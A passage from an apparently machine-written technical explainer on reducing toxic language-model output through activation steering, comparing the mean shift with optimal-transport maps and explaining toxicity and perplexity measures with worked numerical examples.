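# Reducing toxic language-model output by optimal transport of activations

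## Toxic text, activations and how detoxification is measured

Detoxifying a language model means making it produce less insulting, hateful or obscene text. Developers can train the model further on clean text, filter its output, or change the numbers it computes while producing each word. The last approach, activation steering, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies a correction each time the model runs. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It provides a family of such corrections, and researchers have tested several of them on toxic text since 2024. The main question in this line of work is whether these corrections work better than the simplest alternative, adding the same fixed vector every time, and how much they reduce the quality of the writing.

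Toxic output starts with the training data. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found a significant amount of offensive material in the web pages on which OpenAI had trained its GPT-2 model. They also gave GPT-2 harmless sentence openings and drew 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. A blocklist of swear words lowered that figure only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. The strongest method, PPLM, adjusted the model's internal vectors with the help of a toxicity classifier and reached 17%, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Much of the appeal of steering is that it avoids this slowdown, because researchers compute the correction once, in advance, and applying it takes almost no extra time.

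### How a model writes, and where a correction can go

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, 2,304 numbers long in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer then updates that vector in two steps. An attention step gathers information from the earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. A small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.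 Layer normalisation steps also rescale vectors to a standard size. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given point in this process. Anyone with access to the model's internals can change an activation before the model continues its computation. The usual places to do this are the residual stream and the outputs of the attention, MLP and normalisation steps.

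It matters a good deal where in the model activations are changed. A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, which may amplify or distort it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, avoid this by changing only the last activation before the model computes its probabilities, so the correction affects only the choice of the next token. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, change activations in layers throughout the model. They got their best toxicity results by changing the normalisation outputs in Gemma 2 2B and the attention outputs in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which lacks the extra normalisation steps that Gemma has after attention and after the MLP. They offer what they call a naive explanation, that normalisation keeps toxic and non-toxic activations within a reasonable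 range and so makes a map between them more reliable.

### Two clouds and the mean shift

Researchers need example texts to find a correction, and most take them from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public collection of online comments that people have labeled for toxicity. They run the model on toxic and non-toxic comments and record the activations at the chosen place in the model. Each comment has many tokens, so they reduce its activations to a single vector. Singh and colleagues keep the activation of the last token, since only that token has the whole comment as context, while Rodríguez and colleagues average over all tokens. Each comment then becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the toxic and non-toxic comments form two clouds of points.

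The toxic and non-toxic clouds differ because the model is trained to predict what comes next, and the text that follows an insult is unlike the text that follows a recipe. If activations carried no information about tone, the model's predictions would be worse. The clouds overlap, but they have different centres and widths. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of individual coordinates in Gemma 2 2B and found that it differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences. In optimal transport terms, the toxic cloud is a sample from the source distribution and the non-toxic cloud is a sample from the target distribution.

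The mean shift is the simplest way to move one cloud towards the other. Write mₛ for the average of the toxic activations and mₜ for the average of the non-toxic ones. The mean shift replaces an activation a with

a′ = a + λ(mₜ − mₛ),

where the strength λ sets how far the activation moves. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that the toxic average was (4, 1) and the non-toxic average (1, 3). The vector to add is then (−3, 2). At λ = 1 an activation at (5, 0) moves to (2, 2), and at λ = 0.5 it stops halfway, at (3.5, 1). The same vector serves for every activation, whatever its position in the cloud. The method goes under several names in the literature, among them mean matching, difference-in-means, CAA (contrastive activation addition) and Mean-AcT.

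Singh and colleagues gave the mean shift a justification that it had lacked. They showed that, among all affine maps (those that multiply an activation by a matrix and then add a vector) that move the toxic average onto the non-toxic one, the mean shift changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. If the average moves a distance d, the average squared distance moved by the individual points is at least d², and it equals d² when every point makes the same move.

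The mean shift cannot change the shape of a cloud of activations. Suppose that in the first coordinate of the example, toxic activations range from 2 to 6 and non-toxic ones from 0.5 to 1.5. After the shift, the toxic activations range from −1 to 3. Their average now matches the non-toxic average, but many of them lie above or below the range that the model produces on non-toxic text. Transport maps can correct the spread as well as the average.

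### Measuring toxicity

Nearly all the experiments draw their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a test set that Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 English sentences on web pages linked from Reddit. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, and about 77,000 are not.

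Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the text is toxic, meaning a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily nastier. They set the threshold for toxicity at 0.5. When they checked 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written text.

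From these scores they built two measures, both over 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often the model slips at all.

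If one prompt's three continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for toxicity, and another's score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the maxima are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5. One of the two prompts has a continuation that scores above 0.5, so the toxicity probability is also 0.5, even though only one of the six continuations is toxic. Later papers word the definition of toxicity probability loosely. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), for instance, describes it as the fraction of outputs that score above 0.5, which, read literally, would be one in six here.

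Both measures also depend on the number of draws. If every continuation had the same independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic text for 48% of prompts, which is GPT-2's figure on harmless openings. Five draws would produce one for 12%. Real prompts differ in how risky they are, so GPT-2's average rate must be somewhat above 2.6%. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses five draws, so the *RealToxicityPrompts* entry in AIMS, a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, lists its results as not directly comparable with the original metrics.

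Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without giving the new models version numbers, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Scores from different years are therefore on different scales. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of the service.

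Newer experiments mostly use a simpler measure, the share of outputs that a classifier flags. Rodríguez and colleagues sample 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, let the model continue each one once, and score the continuations with a public toxicity classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. They repeat this five times and average the rates. Without steering, the classifier flags 4.17% of outputs from Gemma 2 2B and 5.80% from Llama 3 8B, or about 42 and 58 texts in a thousand. After successful steering only a handful remain, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between two methods mean little.

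The same researchers also use a language model as a judge. They prompt the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, without worked examples, to label each continuation as toxic or not. The judge is much stricter than the classifier, marking 13.42% of the unsteered Gemma outputs as toxic, more than three times the classifier's share. Reductions in toxicity are easier to compare across the two measures than absolute levels.

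### Measuring damage

A model that outputs random words is not toxic. Every toxicity figure therefore needs a companion that shows whether the model still works, and the commonest companion is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If steering lowers only the last probability, from 1/8 to 1/128, the product becomes 1/4,096 and this one badly predicted token doubles the perplexity to 8.

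Papers use this formula in two different ways. Fixed-text perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts text written by people, typically 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Generation perplexity measures how well a second, unsteered model predicts text written by the steered model. Papers often report generation perplexity as "fluency", although lower values are better. Its value depends on the second model. Singh and colleagues use GPT-2 XL and get 24.66 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, while Rodríguez and colleagues use Mistral 7B and get 6.68 for unsteered Gemma 2 2B, so the two figures are not comparable.

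The two perplexities can lead to opposite conclusions about a steered model. If a prompt breaks off in the middle of a quarrel, the second model might give each token of an insulting continuation a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, and each token of a polite one a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. A steering method that reliably replaces insults with courtesy then quadruples the generation perplexity, even if the steered model writes faultless English and its predictions on Wikipedia have not changed. A broken model that keeps repeating one phrase, on the other hand, can score very well on generation perplexity. Once the pattern is clear, the second model predicts each further token with a probability of, say, 0.9, and the perplexity drops to about 1.1.

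The table below shows a real case from Rodríguez and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B. It includes ActAdd, an early steering method that adds the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts.

| | Outputs flagged by classifier | Fixed-text perplexity (Wikipedia) | Generation perplexity (Mistral 7B) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
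| ActAdd | 3.96% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| Mean shift | 0.54% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |

ActAdd does more damage than the mean shift as measured by fixed-text perplexity, but none as measured by generation perplexity. This is most likely because ActAdd hardly changed what the model wrote in response to these prompts. Its outputs remained about as toxic and predictable as before. Some of the rise in generation perplexity under the mean shift may be due to the detoxification itself, though perplexity alone cannot distinguish this effect from clumsier writing.

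Two further measures cover problems that perplexity misses. The first, distinct n-grams, measures repetition. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams in the output divided by the number of tokens. "The cat saw the cat" has five tokens but three different words, so its distinct 1-gram score is 0.6. A higher score means more varied text, and unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 0.58 for single tokens and 0.85 for pairs. The second, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects from law to physics, usually given with five solved examples before each question ("5-shot"). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A steered model should be as accurate as it was before steering. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) still uses 5-shot MMLU, alongside five rounds of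 1,000 toxicity trials.

A toxicity score can mislead badly on its own. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025), Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied the mean shift to the residual stream of DeepSeek 7B at every layer, using a vector computed from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The share of flagged outputs fell from 4.30% to 0.07%, the lowest figure in their comparison. But Wikipedia perplexity rose from 8.49 to more than 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48% to 23%, no better than guessing. When they applied the same shift only at the middle layer, the model largely kept its performance, but its toxicity did not fall.

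Steering strength also complicates comparisons between methods. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out, stronger steering generally lowers toxicity but can worsen both Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, so almost any method can win on toxicity if it is applied strongly enough. A fair test keeps this damage roughly equal across methods. The table above therefore reports each method at the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point.

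### The first steering vectors on toxic prompts

Steering with a fixed vector predates its analysis as transport. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced ActAdd (activation addition), which needs no dataset. The user picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at one layer. ActAdd then multiplies the difference between the two recordings by a coefficient the user chooses and adds the result to the residual stream at the same layer when the model processes the actual prompt. The difference between two single prompts only roughly approximates the difference between two averages, and the coefficient has no natural upper limit, so finding a good value takes trial and error.

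A later revision of the paper has results for ActAdd on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With ActAdd, the Perspective score of Meta's older OPT model was 0.112, against 0.134 without steering, a reduction of about 16%. Generation perplexity was 13.8, against 8.9. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. The gains are modest, and the one on OPT is hard to interpret because Turner and colleagues reused baseline figures from earlier work that sampled text with different settings.

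*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) replaced the pair of prompts with a dataset. The paper starts from the observation that a model's activations cluster around a nonzero vector b, which is unrelated to the topic or tone of any particular text. The average activation over a set of affectionate sentences is therefore b plus a component specific to affection, and b is large enough to obscure that component. Mean-centring removes b by subtracting the average activation over a sample of general training text.

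Jorgensen and colleagues tested centred vectors on GPT-2 Small by having it continue the first halves of toxic comments. A centred vector made from affectionate sentences written by GPT-3.5 gave less toxic and more positive continuations than the uncentred vector or ActAdd with "Love" and "Hate". A centred vector made from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, which is closer to what a developer would want. However, they tuned each method for minimum toxicity, and that criterion alone does not exclude broken text.

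The mean shift needs no separate centring step because the toxic and non-toxic averages both contain b. Subtracting one average from the other cancels b and leaves the difference between the two kinds of text.

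## How optimal transport maps one distribution onto another

Unlike the mean shift, optimal transport can move an activation differently depending on where it lies in the toxic cloud. The problem dates to 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least work. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) restates his question in terms of probability, with the pile as the source distribution and the ditch as the target.

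### Transport maps, couplings and the Wasserstein-2 distance

A transport map is a function T that sends each source point a to a destination T(a) so that the destinations together follow the target distribution. Many functions do this, and the optimal one has the lowest average cost. In Monge's formulation, the cost of a move is the distance travelled. In work on activations, it is the squared distance, so one move of length 2 counts as much as four moves of length 1.

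Sometimes no transport map exists. Chewi and colleagues give the example of a source with all its mass at 0 and a target with half its mass at −1 and half at 1. A map can send 0 to only one place, so no map can produce this target. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at one point to split. He looked for a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows the source and Y follows the target. In the example, the coupling sends half of the mass at 0 to −1 and the other half to 1.

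Suppose activations have one coordinate, with two toxic activations at 1 and 3 and two non-toxic ones at 0 and 2. One coupling sends 1 to 0 and 3 to 2, for an average squared distance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Another sends 1 to 2 and 3 to 0, for an average of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The independent coupling, in which knowing X gives no information about Y, splits each toxic activation evenly between the two destinations, for an average of (1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3. This coupling exists for any two distributions, so Kantorovich's problem always has at least one candidate.

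The Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ between two distributions is the square root of the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

W₂² = minimum over all couplings of the average of |X − Y|².

In the example the minimum is 1, so the distance is also 1. The Wasserstein-2 distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they move apart. The total variation distance, a common alternative, doesn't always grow in this way. When each distribution sits on a single point, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the points differ, no matter how close or far apart they are.

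Couplings suit the toxicity data because no toxic comment in the collection is paired with a polite version, so the data do not show where a particular toxic activation ought to go. Biologists have the same problem when they study how cells develop. Measuring a cell's genetic activity usually destroys it, so they cannot measure the same cell twice. In both cases, optimal transport supplies the missing pairs by assuming that the points moved as little as possible overall. For activations this is only an assumption, and the pairing that minimizes movement may match an insult about someone's cooking with a polite remark about something else.

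Steering needs a map because the program has to replace each activation with a single vector. Yann Brenier proved in 1987 that the coupling that minimizes average squared distance is a map whenever the source has a density, meaning that its mass is not concentrated on points or thin surfaces. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, adds that this map is unique, except in regions where the source has no mass. Brenier also showed that the map is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a map never reverses the order of two points. A linear map has this form if its matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It can stretch and shrink the cloud along perpendicular directions, but it cannot rotate or reflect it.

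Recorded activations are a finite set of points and have no density. If the two sets contain equally many points, some optimal coupling matches them one to one. This matching is defined only for the recorded points, so steering methods need a formula for T that covers the whole space, including new activations that arise while the model writes. Such a formula exists in a few cases.

### One coordinate: matching percentiles

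With a single coordinate, the optimal map keeps the points in order. Take two source points a < a′ and two target points b < b′. The total squared distance is larger for the crossed matching than for the ordered one by 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b), which is always positive. In the example above, this is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the difference between the totals of 10 and 2. Removing a crossing therefore always reduces the total, so the optimal matching sends the smallest source point to the smallest target point, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on. A computer can find this matching just by sorting the two lists.

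For distributions in general, the same rule takes the form

T(a) = Qₜ(Fₛ(a)).

Here Fₛ is the cumulative distribution function of the source, which gives the fraction of toxic activations at or below a. Qₜ is the quantile function of the target, which takes a fraction and gives the value that this fraction of non-toxic activations is at or below. So an activation at the 90th percentile of the toxic distribution moves to the 90th percentile of the non-toxic one.

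If both distributions are Gaussian (bell curves), with means mₛ and mₜ and standard deviations σₛ and σₜ, the percentile rule becomes a straight line:

T(a) = mₜ + (σₜ/σₛ)(a − mₛ).

Suppose that toxic activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and non-toxic activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A toxic activation of 4 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean, at about the 98th percentile. Optimal transport maps it to 1, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. The mean shift subtracts 2 from every activation, so it maps 4 to 2, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. The model would produce a value that high on non-toxic text about three times in 100,000.

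For one-dimensional Gaussians, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is

W₂² = (mₛ − mₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)²,

which here gives 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The mean shift costs only 4, since every activation moves by exactly 2. It is cheaper because it leaves part of the job undone, and the remaining 0.25 is the price of narrowing the cloud.

The straight-line formula also applies to data that are not Gaussian, but then it matches only the mean and the standard deviation. The table below compares the maps on four toxic activations (1, 2, 3 and 10) and four non-toxic ones (0, 1, 2 and 3).

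| Toxic activation | After the mean shift | After the Gaussian map | After the quantile map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.40 | 3 |

The mean shift leaves the outlier far outside the non-toxic range. The Gaussian map brings it almost back into that range, but squeezes the other three activations together to match the target's overall spread. Only the quantile map reproduces the target exactly, but it takes the most storage: a full list of percentiles for each coordinate, compared with one multiplier and one constant for the Gaussian map. Rodríguez and colleagues chose straight-line maps for this reason, although they fit the slope by regression on the sorted values instead of calculating it from the two standard deviations.

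### Gaussian clouds in many dimensions

In more than one dimension there is no natural order of points, so sorting no longer works. Gaussian distributions still have an exact formula. The mean vector and the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, describe a Gaussian cloud completely. Write Σₛ and Σₜ for the covariance matrices of the toxic and the non-toxic activations. The optimal map is

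T(a) = mₜ + W(a − mₛ), with W = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2),

where the power 1/2 denotes the matrix square root.

The formula for W follows from two requirements. Multiplying a cloud by W changes its covariance from Σₛ to WΣₛWᵀ, and this must equal Σₜ. By Brenier's result W must also be symmetric without negative eigenvalues, so the first requirement becomes WΣₛW = Σₜ. Multiplying both sides by Σₛ^(1/2) from the left and from the right turns this into

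(Σₛ^(1/2) W Σₛ^(1/2))² = Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2).

Taking the square root and then removing the outer factors leaves W.

The activation-steering literature usually credits this result to Knott and Smith's *On the optimal mapping of distributions* (1984), which shows that a map minimizes the expected squared distance if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite (without negative eigenvalues) everywhere. Knott and Smith prove this by assigning a number to each source point and each target point. The two numbers for any pair never add up to more than the squared distance between the points, and they add up to exactly that distance for the pairs that the map creates. The average sum depends only on the two distributions, so it is the same for every coupling. No coupling can therefore have an expected squared distance below this average, and the map's expected squared distance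 equals it. Knott and Smith give the Gaussian formula as a "simple example". Singh and colleagues later derived the same W by looking for the smallest affine change to activations that matches both means and covariances.

The squared distance again has one part for the means and one for the shapes of the clouds:

W₂² = |mₛ − mₜ|² + trace(Σₛ + Σₜ − 2(Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2)).

If the two covariance matrices are equal, the second part vanishes and W becomes the identity matrix. The map is then T(a) = a + mₜ − mₛ, which is the mean shift at full strength. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) makes the same point, that the difference in means is an optimal transport map for Gaussians with equal covariances. Anyone who expects a transport map to work better than a fixed vector therefore assumes that toxic and non-toxic activations differ in spread or correlation, and that this difference affects what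 the model writes.

Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, but much of the result still holds. For any two distributions, the formula gives the mapped cloud the target's mean and covariance, so "mean-and-covariance map" is a better name for it outside the Gaussian case. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) notes that it is also the best map of its linear type. According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the distance between two Gaussians is a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the same respective means and covariances. For the four activations in the table, the Gaussian formula gives a squared distance of about 12.1, while the true value, given by the quantile map, is 13. Peyré adds that the formula is also exact when both clouds are shifted and stretched copies of the same round distribution, whatever its profile.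 If the source has one hump and the target has two separate ones, however, no linear map can create the gap.

### What a coordinate-wise map misses

Two coordinates are enough to show how the full map differs from a coordinate-wise one. Suppose each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1 in both clouds. The correlation between the coordinates is +0.8 in the toxic cloud, so they tend to be high or low together, and −0.8 in the non-toxic cloud, so one tends to be high when the other is low.

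The toxic and non-toxic activations have the same distribution in the first coordinate and the same distribution in the second, so a coordinate-wise map leaves the toxic activations unchanged. A mean shift also changes nothing, because the means are equal. Yet the joint distributions differ, with a squared distance of 1.6 between them.

The full map works along the diagonals. In the direction (1, 1), along which both coordinates rise together, the toxic cloud has variance 1.8 and the non-toxic cloud 0.2. In the direction (1, −1) the two variances are the other way round. W therefore shrinks the first direction by a factor of √(1.8/0.2) = 3 and stretches the second by the same factor. In the original coordinates,

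W = ( 5/3 −4/3 ; −4/3 5/3 ),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The activation (1, 1) moves to (1/3, 1/3), and (1, −1) moves to (3, −3). Each direction contributes (√1.8 − √0.2)² = 0.8 to the squared distance, which makes 1.6 in all.

Other maps also turn the first cloud into the second. The simplest reverses the sign of the second coordinate, which changes the correlation from +0.8 to −0.8. This moves each activation by twice the size of its second coordinate, so the average squared distance is 4, which is 2.5 times the minimum. The map's matrix is symmetric but has a negative eigenvalue, so it fails Knott and Smith's condition.

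This example shows that two clouds can look identical in each coordinate taken separately and still be far apart. It is extreme, and the correlations in a real model may not differ this much between toxic and non-toxic text. Whether such cases matter for toxicity has to be tested empirically.

### Partial transport

A full move to the target may be more than a user wants. Partial transport stops each activation part of the way along the straight line to its destination:

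T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

The strength λ sets how far each activation moves, from no change at λ = 0 to the full transport at λ = 1. For the mean shift, the formula reduces to a + λ(mₜ − mₛ), so λ has the same meaning for both methods.

In the one-coordinate example, λ = 0.5 moves the activation of 4 to 2.5, halfway between 4 and 1. The cloud then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.75, both halfway between the toxic and non-toxic values. In the two-coordinate example, the same λ multiplies distances along one diagonal by 2/3 and along the other by 2. The variance along both diagonals becomes 0.8, so the cloud is round and its correlation is zero, halfway between +0.8 and −0.8.

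This path between two distributions is called displacement interpolation, and the mathematician Robert McCann developed its theory in the 1990s. Peyré notes that the cloud travels at constant speed, so at strength λ it has covered a fraction λ of the Wasserstein-2 distance. He also notes that two different activations never land on the same spot while λ is below 1, so partial transport preserves the information about where each activation started.

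Strengths above 1 are riskier for a transport map than for a fixed vector. In the one-coordinate example, where T(a) = 0.5(a − 2), setting λ = 2 gives −a + (a − 2) = −2. Every activation becomes −2, so the coordinate no longer carries any information. Above λ = 2, the order of the activations reverses. The mean shift also overshoots at λ = 2, but it preserves the differences between activations. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore restrict λ to the range from 0 to 1, which they regard as an advantage over the open-ended multipliers of earlier steering methods.

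### Estimating a map from a few hundred comments

The formulas assume that the distributions are known. In practice, researchers have a few hundred comments of each kind, whose activations have thousands of coordinates, so the optimal map between the samples can be very different from the one between the distributions they were drawn from.

Transport is hardest to estimate without assuming a particular shape for the clouds. Peyré gives the worst-case rate for the Wasserstein distance based on plain rather than squared distance. With n samples in d dimensions, where d is at least 3, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the factor has 694 digits. Smooth distributions allow somewhat faster rates, but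 these are still too slow for a method that has a few hundred samples.

The mean-and-covariance map requires estimating much less, only two means and two covariance matrices. But a covariance matrix in 2,304 dimensions contains about 2.7 million separate numbers, and an estimate from 500 comments can show variation in at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other directions, of which there are at least 1,805, so Σₛ^(−1/2) does not exist and the formula cannot be used to compute W.

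Slightly underestimating the variance can also cause large errors in the map in directions where the toxic activations vary least, because W divides by the spread of the source. In the two-coordinate example, the toxic variance along (1, −1) is 0.2 and the map stretches that direction by 3. If a small sample gave an estimate of 0.02 instead, the stretch would be √(1.8/0.02), or about 9.5.

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026), which studies how activations move from one layer of a model to the next, fits the Gaussian map in just 16 dimensions with 4,000 samples. That gives 250 samples per dimension, compared with about 0.2 for 500 comments in Gemma's full space. Even with this much data, the linear map explained only 39% of the movement at the last layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Movement between layers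 differs from movement between toxic and non-toxic text, but the result suggests that shifting and stretching a whole cloud of activations can miss much of the movement.

A second remedy is shrinkage, which *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) combines with a reduction to a few dimensions. The paper's subject is vision-language models that describe objects missing from the picture, and it moves the activations behind such descriptions towards those behind accurate ones. Before it computes W, it replaces each estimated covariance matrix Σ in k dimensions with

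(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(trace(Σ)/k)I + εI,

where I is the identity matrix. The first two terms mix the estimate with a perfectly round cloud of the same total variance, in a proportion that ρ controls. The tiny number ε makes sure that no variance is exactly zero. With ρ = 0.5 (and ignoring ε), the correlations of ±0.8 in the two-coordinate example become ±0.4, and the stretch falls from 3 to about 1.5. With ρ = 1 the correlations disappear and only the mean shift is left. Shrinkage therefore gives up part of the correction in return for a map that depends less on the accidents of the sample.

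Coordinate-wise maps avoid this problem because each coordinate needs only its own mean and standard deviation, and 500 roughly Gaussian values are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 3%. The maps are also small. The map for a 2,304-dimensional activation consists of 4,608 numbers, while W has 5.3 million entries. Rodríguez and colleagues give two reasons for treating every coordinate separately, which are that estimates are poor in high dimensions and that the maps need to be small and fast. The drawback is that these maps ignore the correlations described above.

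### Sliced distances

Sliced distances are a compromise between comparing single coordinates and comparing whole clouds. They replace a high-dimensional problem with many one-dimensional ones, each of which has the closed-form solution given in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025). The procedure picks a direction, projects both clouds onto it, sorts the projected values and computes the one-dimensional squared distance. It repeats this for many directions and averages the results.

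In the two-coordinate example, projections onto the two axes give a squared distance of 0, as the coordinate-wise comparison did. Projections onto either diagonal give 0.8. The average over all directions is about 0.37, so the sliced distance distinguishes the two clouds. This value is on a different scale from the full squared distance of 1.6, so the two are not directly comparable.

The choice of directions affects which differences a sliced distance can detect. In their later work on end-to-end training, Rodríguez and colleagues use only the coordinate axes. For each coordinate, they sort the n activations from each distribution, average the squared differences between the two sorted lists, and add this average to the total. This distance is fast to compute and easy to differentiate, which makes it a good training objective, but in the two-coordinate example it would be zero from the start,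 so training would correct nothing. A sliced distance also measures only how far apart two clouds are and does not provide a map between them, so a separate procedure has to adjust a map's parameters until the distance is small.

### Entropic regularisation

Entropic regularisation keeps the full-dimensional problem but makes it smoother. Instead of the average squared distance alone, it minimises

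average of |X − Y|² + ε × KL(coupling, independent coupling).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the coupling departs from the independent one, and the number ε (unrelated to the ε used in shrinkage) sets how heavily this departure is penalised. The extra term favours couplings that spread each point over several destinations. It also makes the problem much easier to compute, and Marco Cuturi showed in 2013 that the Sinkhorn algorithm solves it efficiently. The algorithm starts with a table whose entry for each pair of points x and y is exp(−|x − y|²/ε), then alternately rescales the rows and columns until their totals match the two distributions.

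With toxic activations at 1 and 3 and non-toxic ones at 0 and 2, each toxic activation splits its mass between its partner in the ordered matching and the other non-toxic point, in the ratio e^(4/ε) to 1. The partner receives 98% of the mass at ε = 1 but only 62% at ε = 8. *One Vector or Many?*, which applies the method to clusters of activations instead of single ones, calls the result a "sharp plan" when the regulariser is small and a "blurred plan" when it is large.

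Such a plan can be turned into a map by sending each toxic activation to the weighted average of its destinations. At ε = 1, the activations at 1 and 3 move to 0.04 and 1.96, close to the exact answers of 0 and 2. At ε = 8, they move to 0.76 and 1.24. As ε grows further, the stronger regularisation moves all toxic activations towards the mean of the non-toxic ones, which is 1 in this example.

Peyré describes how to extend this map to new activations, as steering requires. The map sends a new activation to a weighted average of all the activations recorded from non-toxic comments, with more weight on the nearby ones. A few hundred recorded activations span only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the average loses whatever was specific to the current text in directions outside that part.

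Regularisation makes the transport cost easier to estimate from samples, but the gain is limited. For a fixed ε, the error in estimating a debiased version of the regularised cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so quadrupling the number of samples, n, halves it. A smaller ε brings the regularised problem closer to the original one, but it also increases the constant in front of 1/√n, and this increase is faster in higher dimensions. After balancing these two effects, Peyré finds that the overall rate again worsens with the dimension.

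## Matching means and covariances in GPT-2 Large

Singh and colleagues compared the mean shift with the mean-and-covariance map on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and activations of 1,280 coordinates. They derived both maps from work on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as gender from a model's activations. They connected the mean-and-covariance map, which they call MiMiC ("minimally modified counterfactuals"), to optimal transport between Gaussians only afterwards.

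### Erasing toxicity and steering away from it

Erasure suits problems of bias. If the activations for a biography contain no information about the person's gender, a program that predicts the person's profession from them cannot discriminate by gender. Toxicity is different because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from non-toxic text has no way to avoid toxic text, and Singh and colleagues warn that it might even write more of it. A developer wants the model to keep the distinction and write only non-toxic text.

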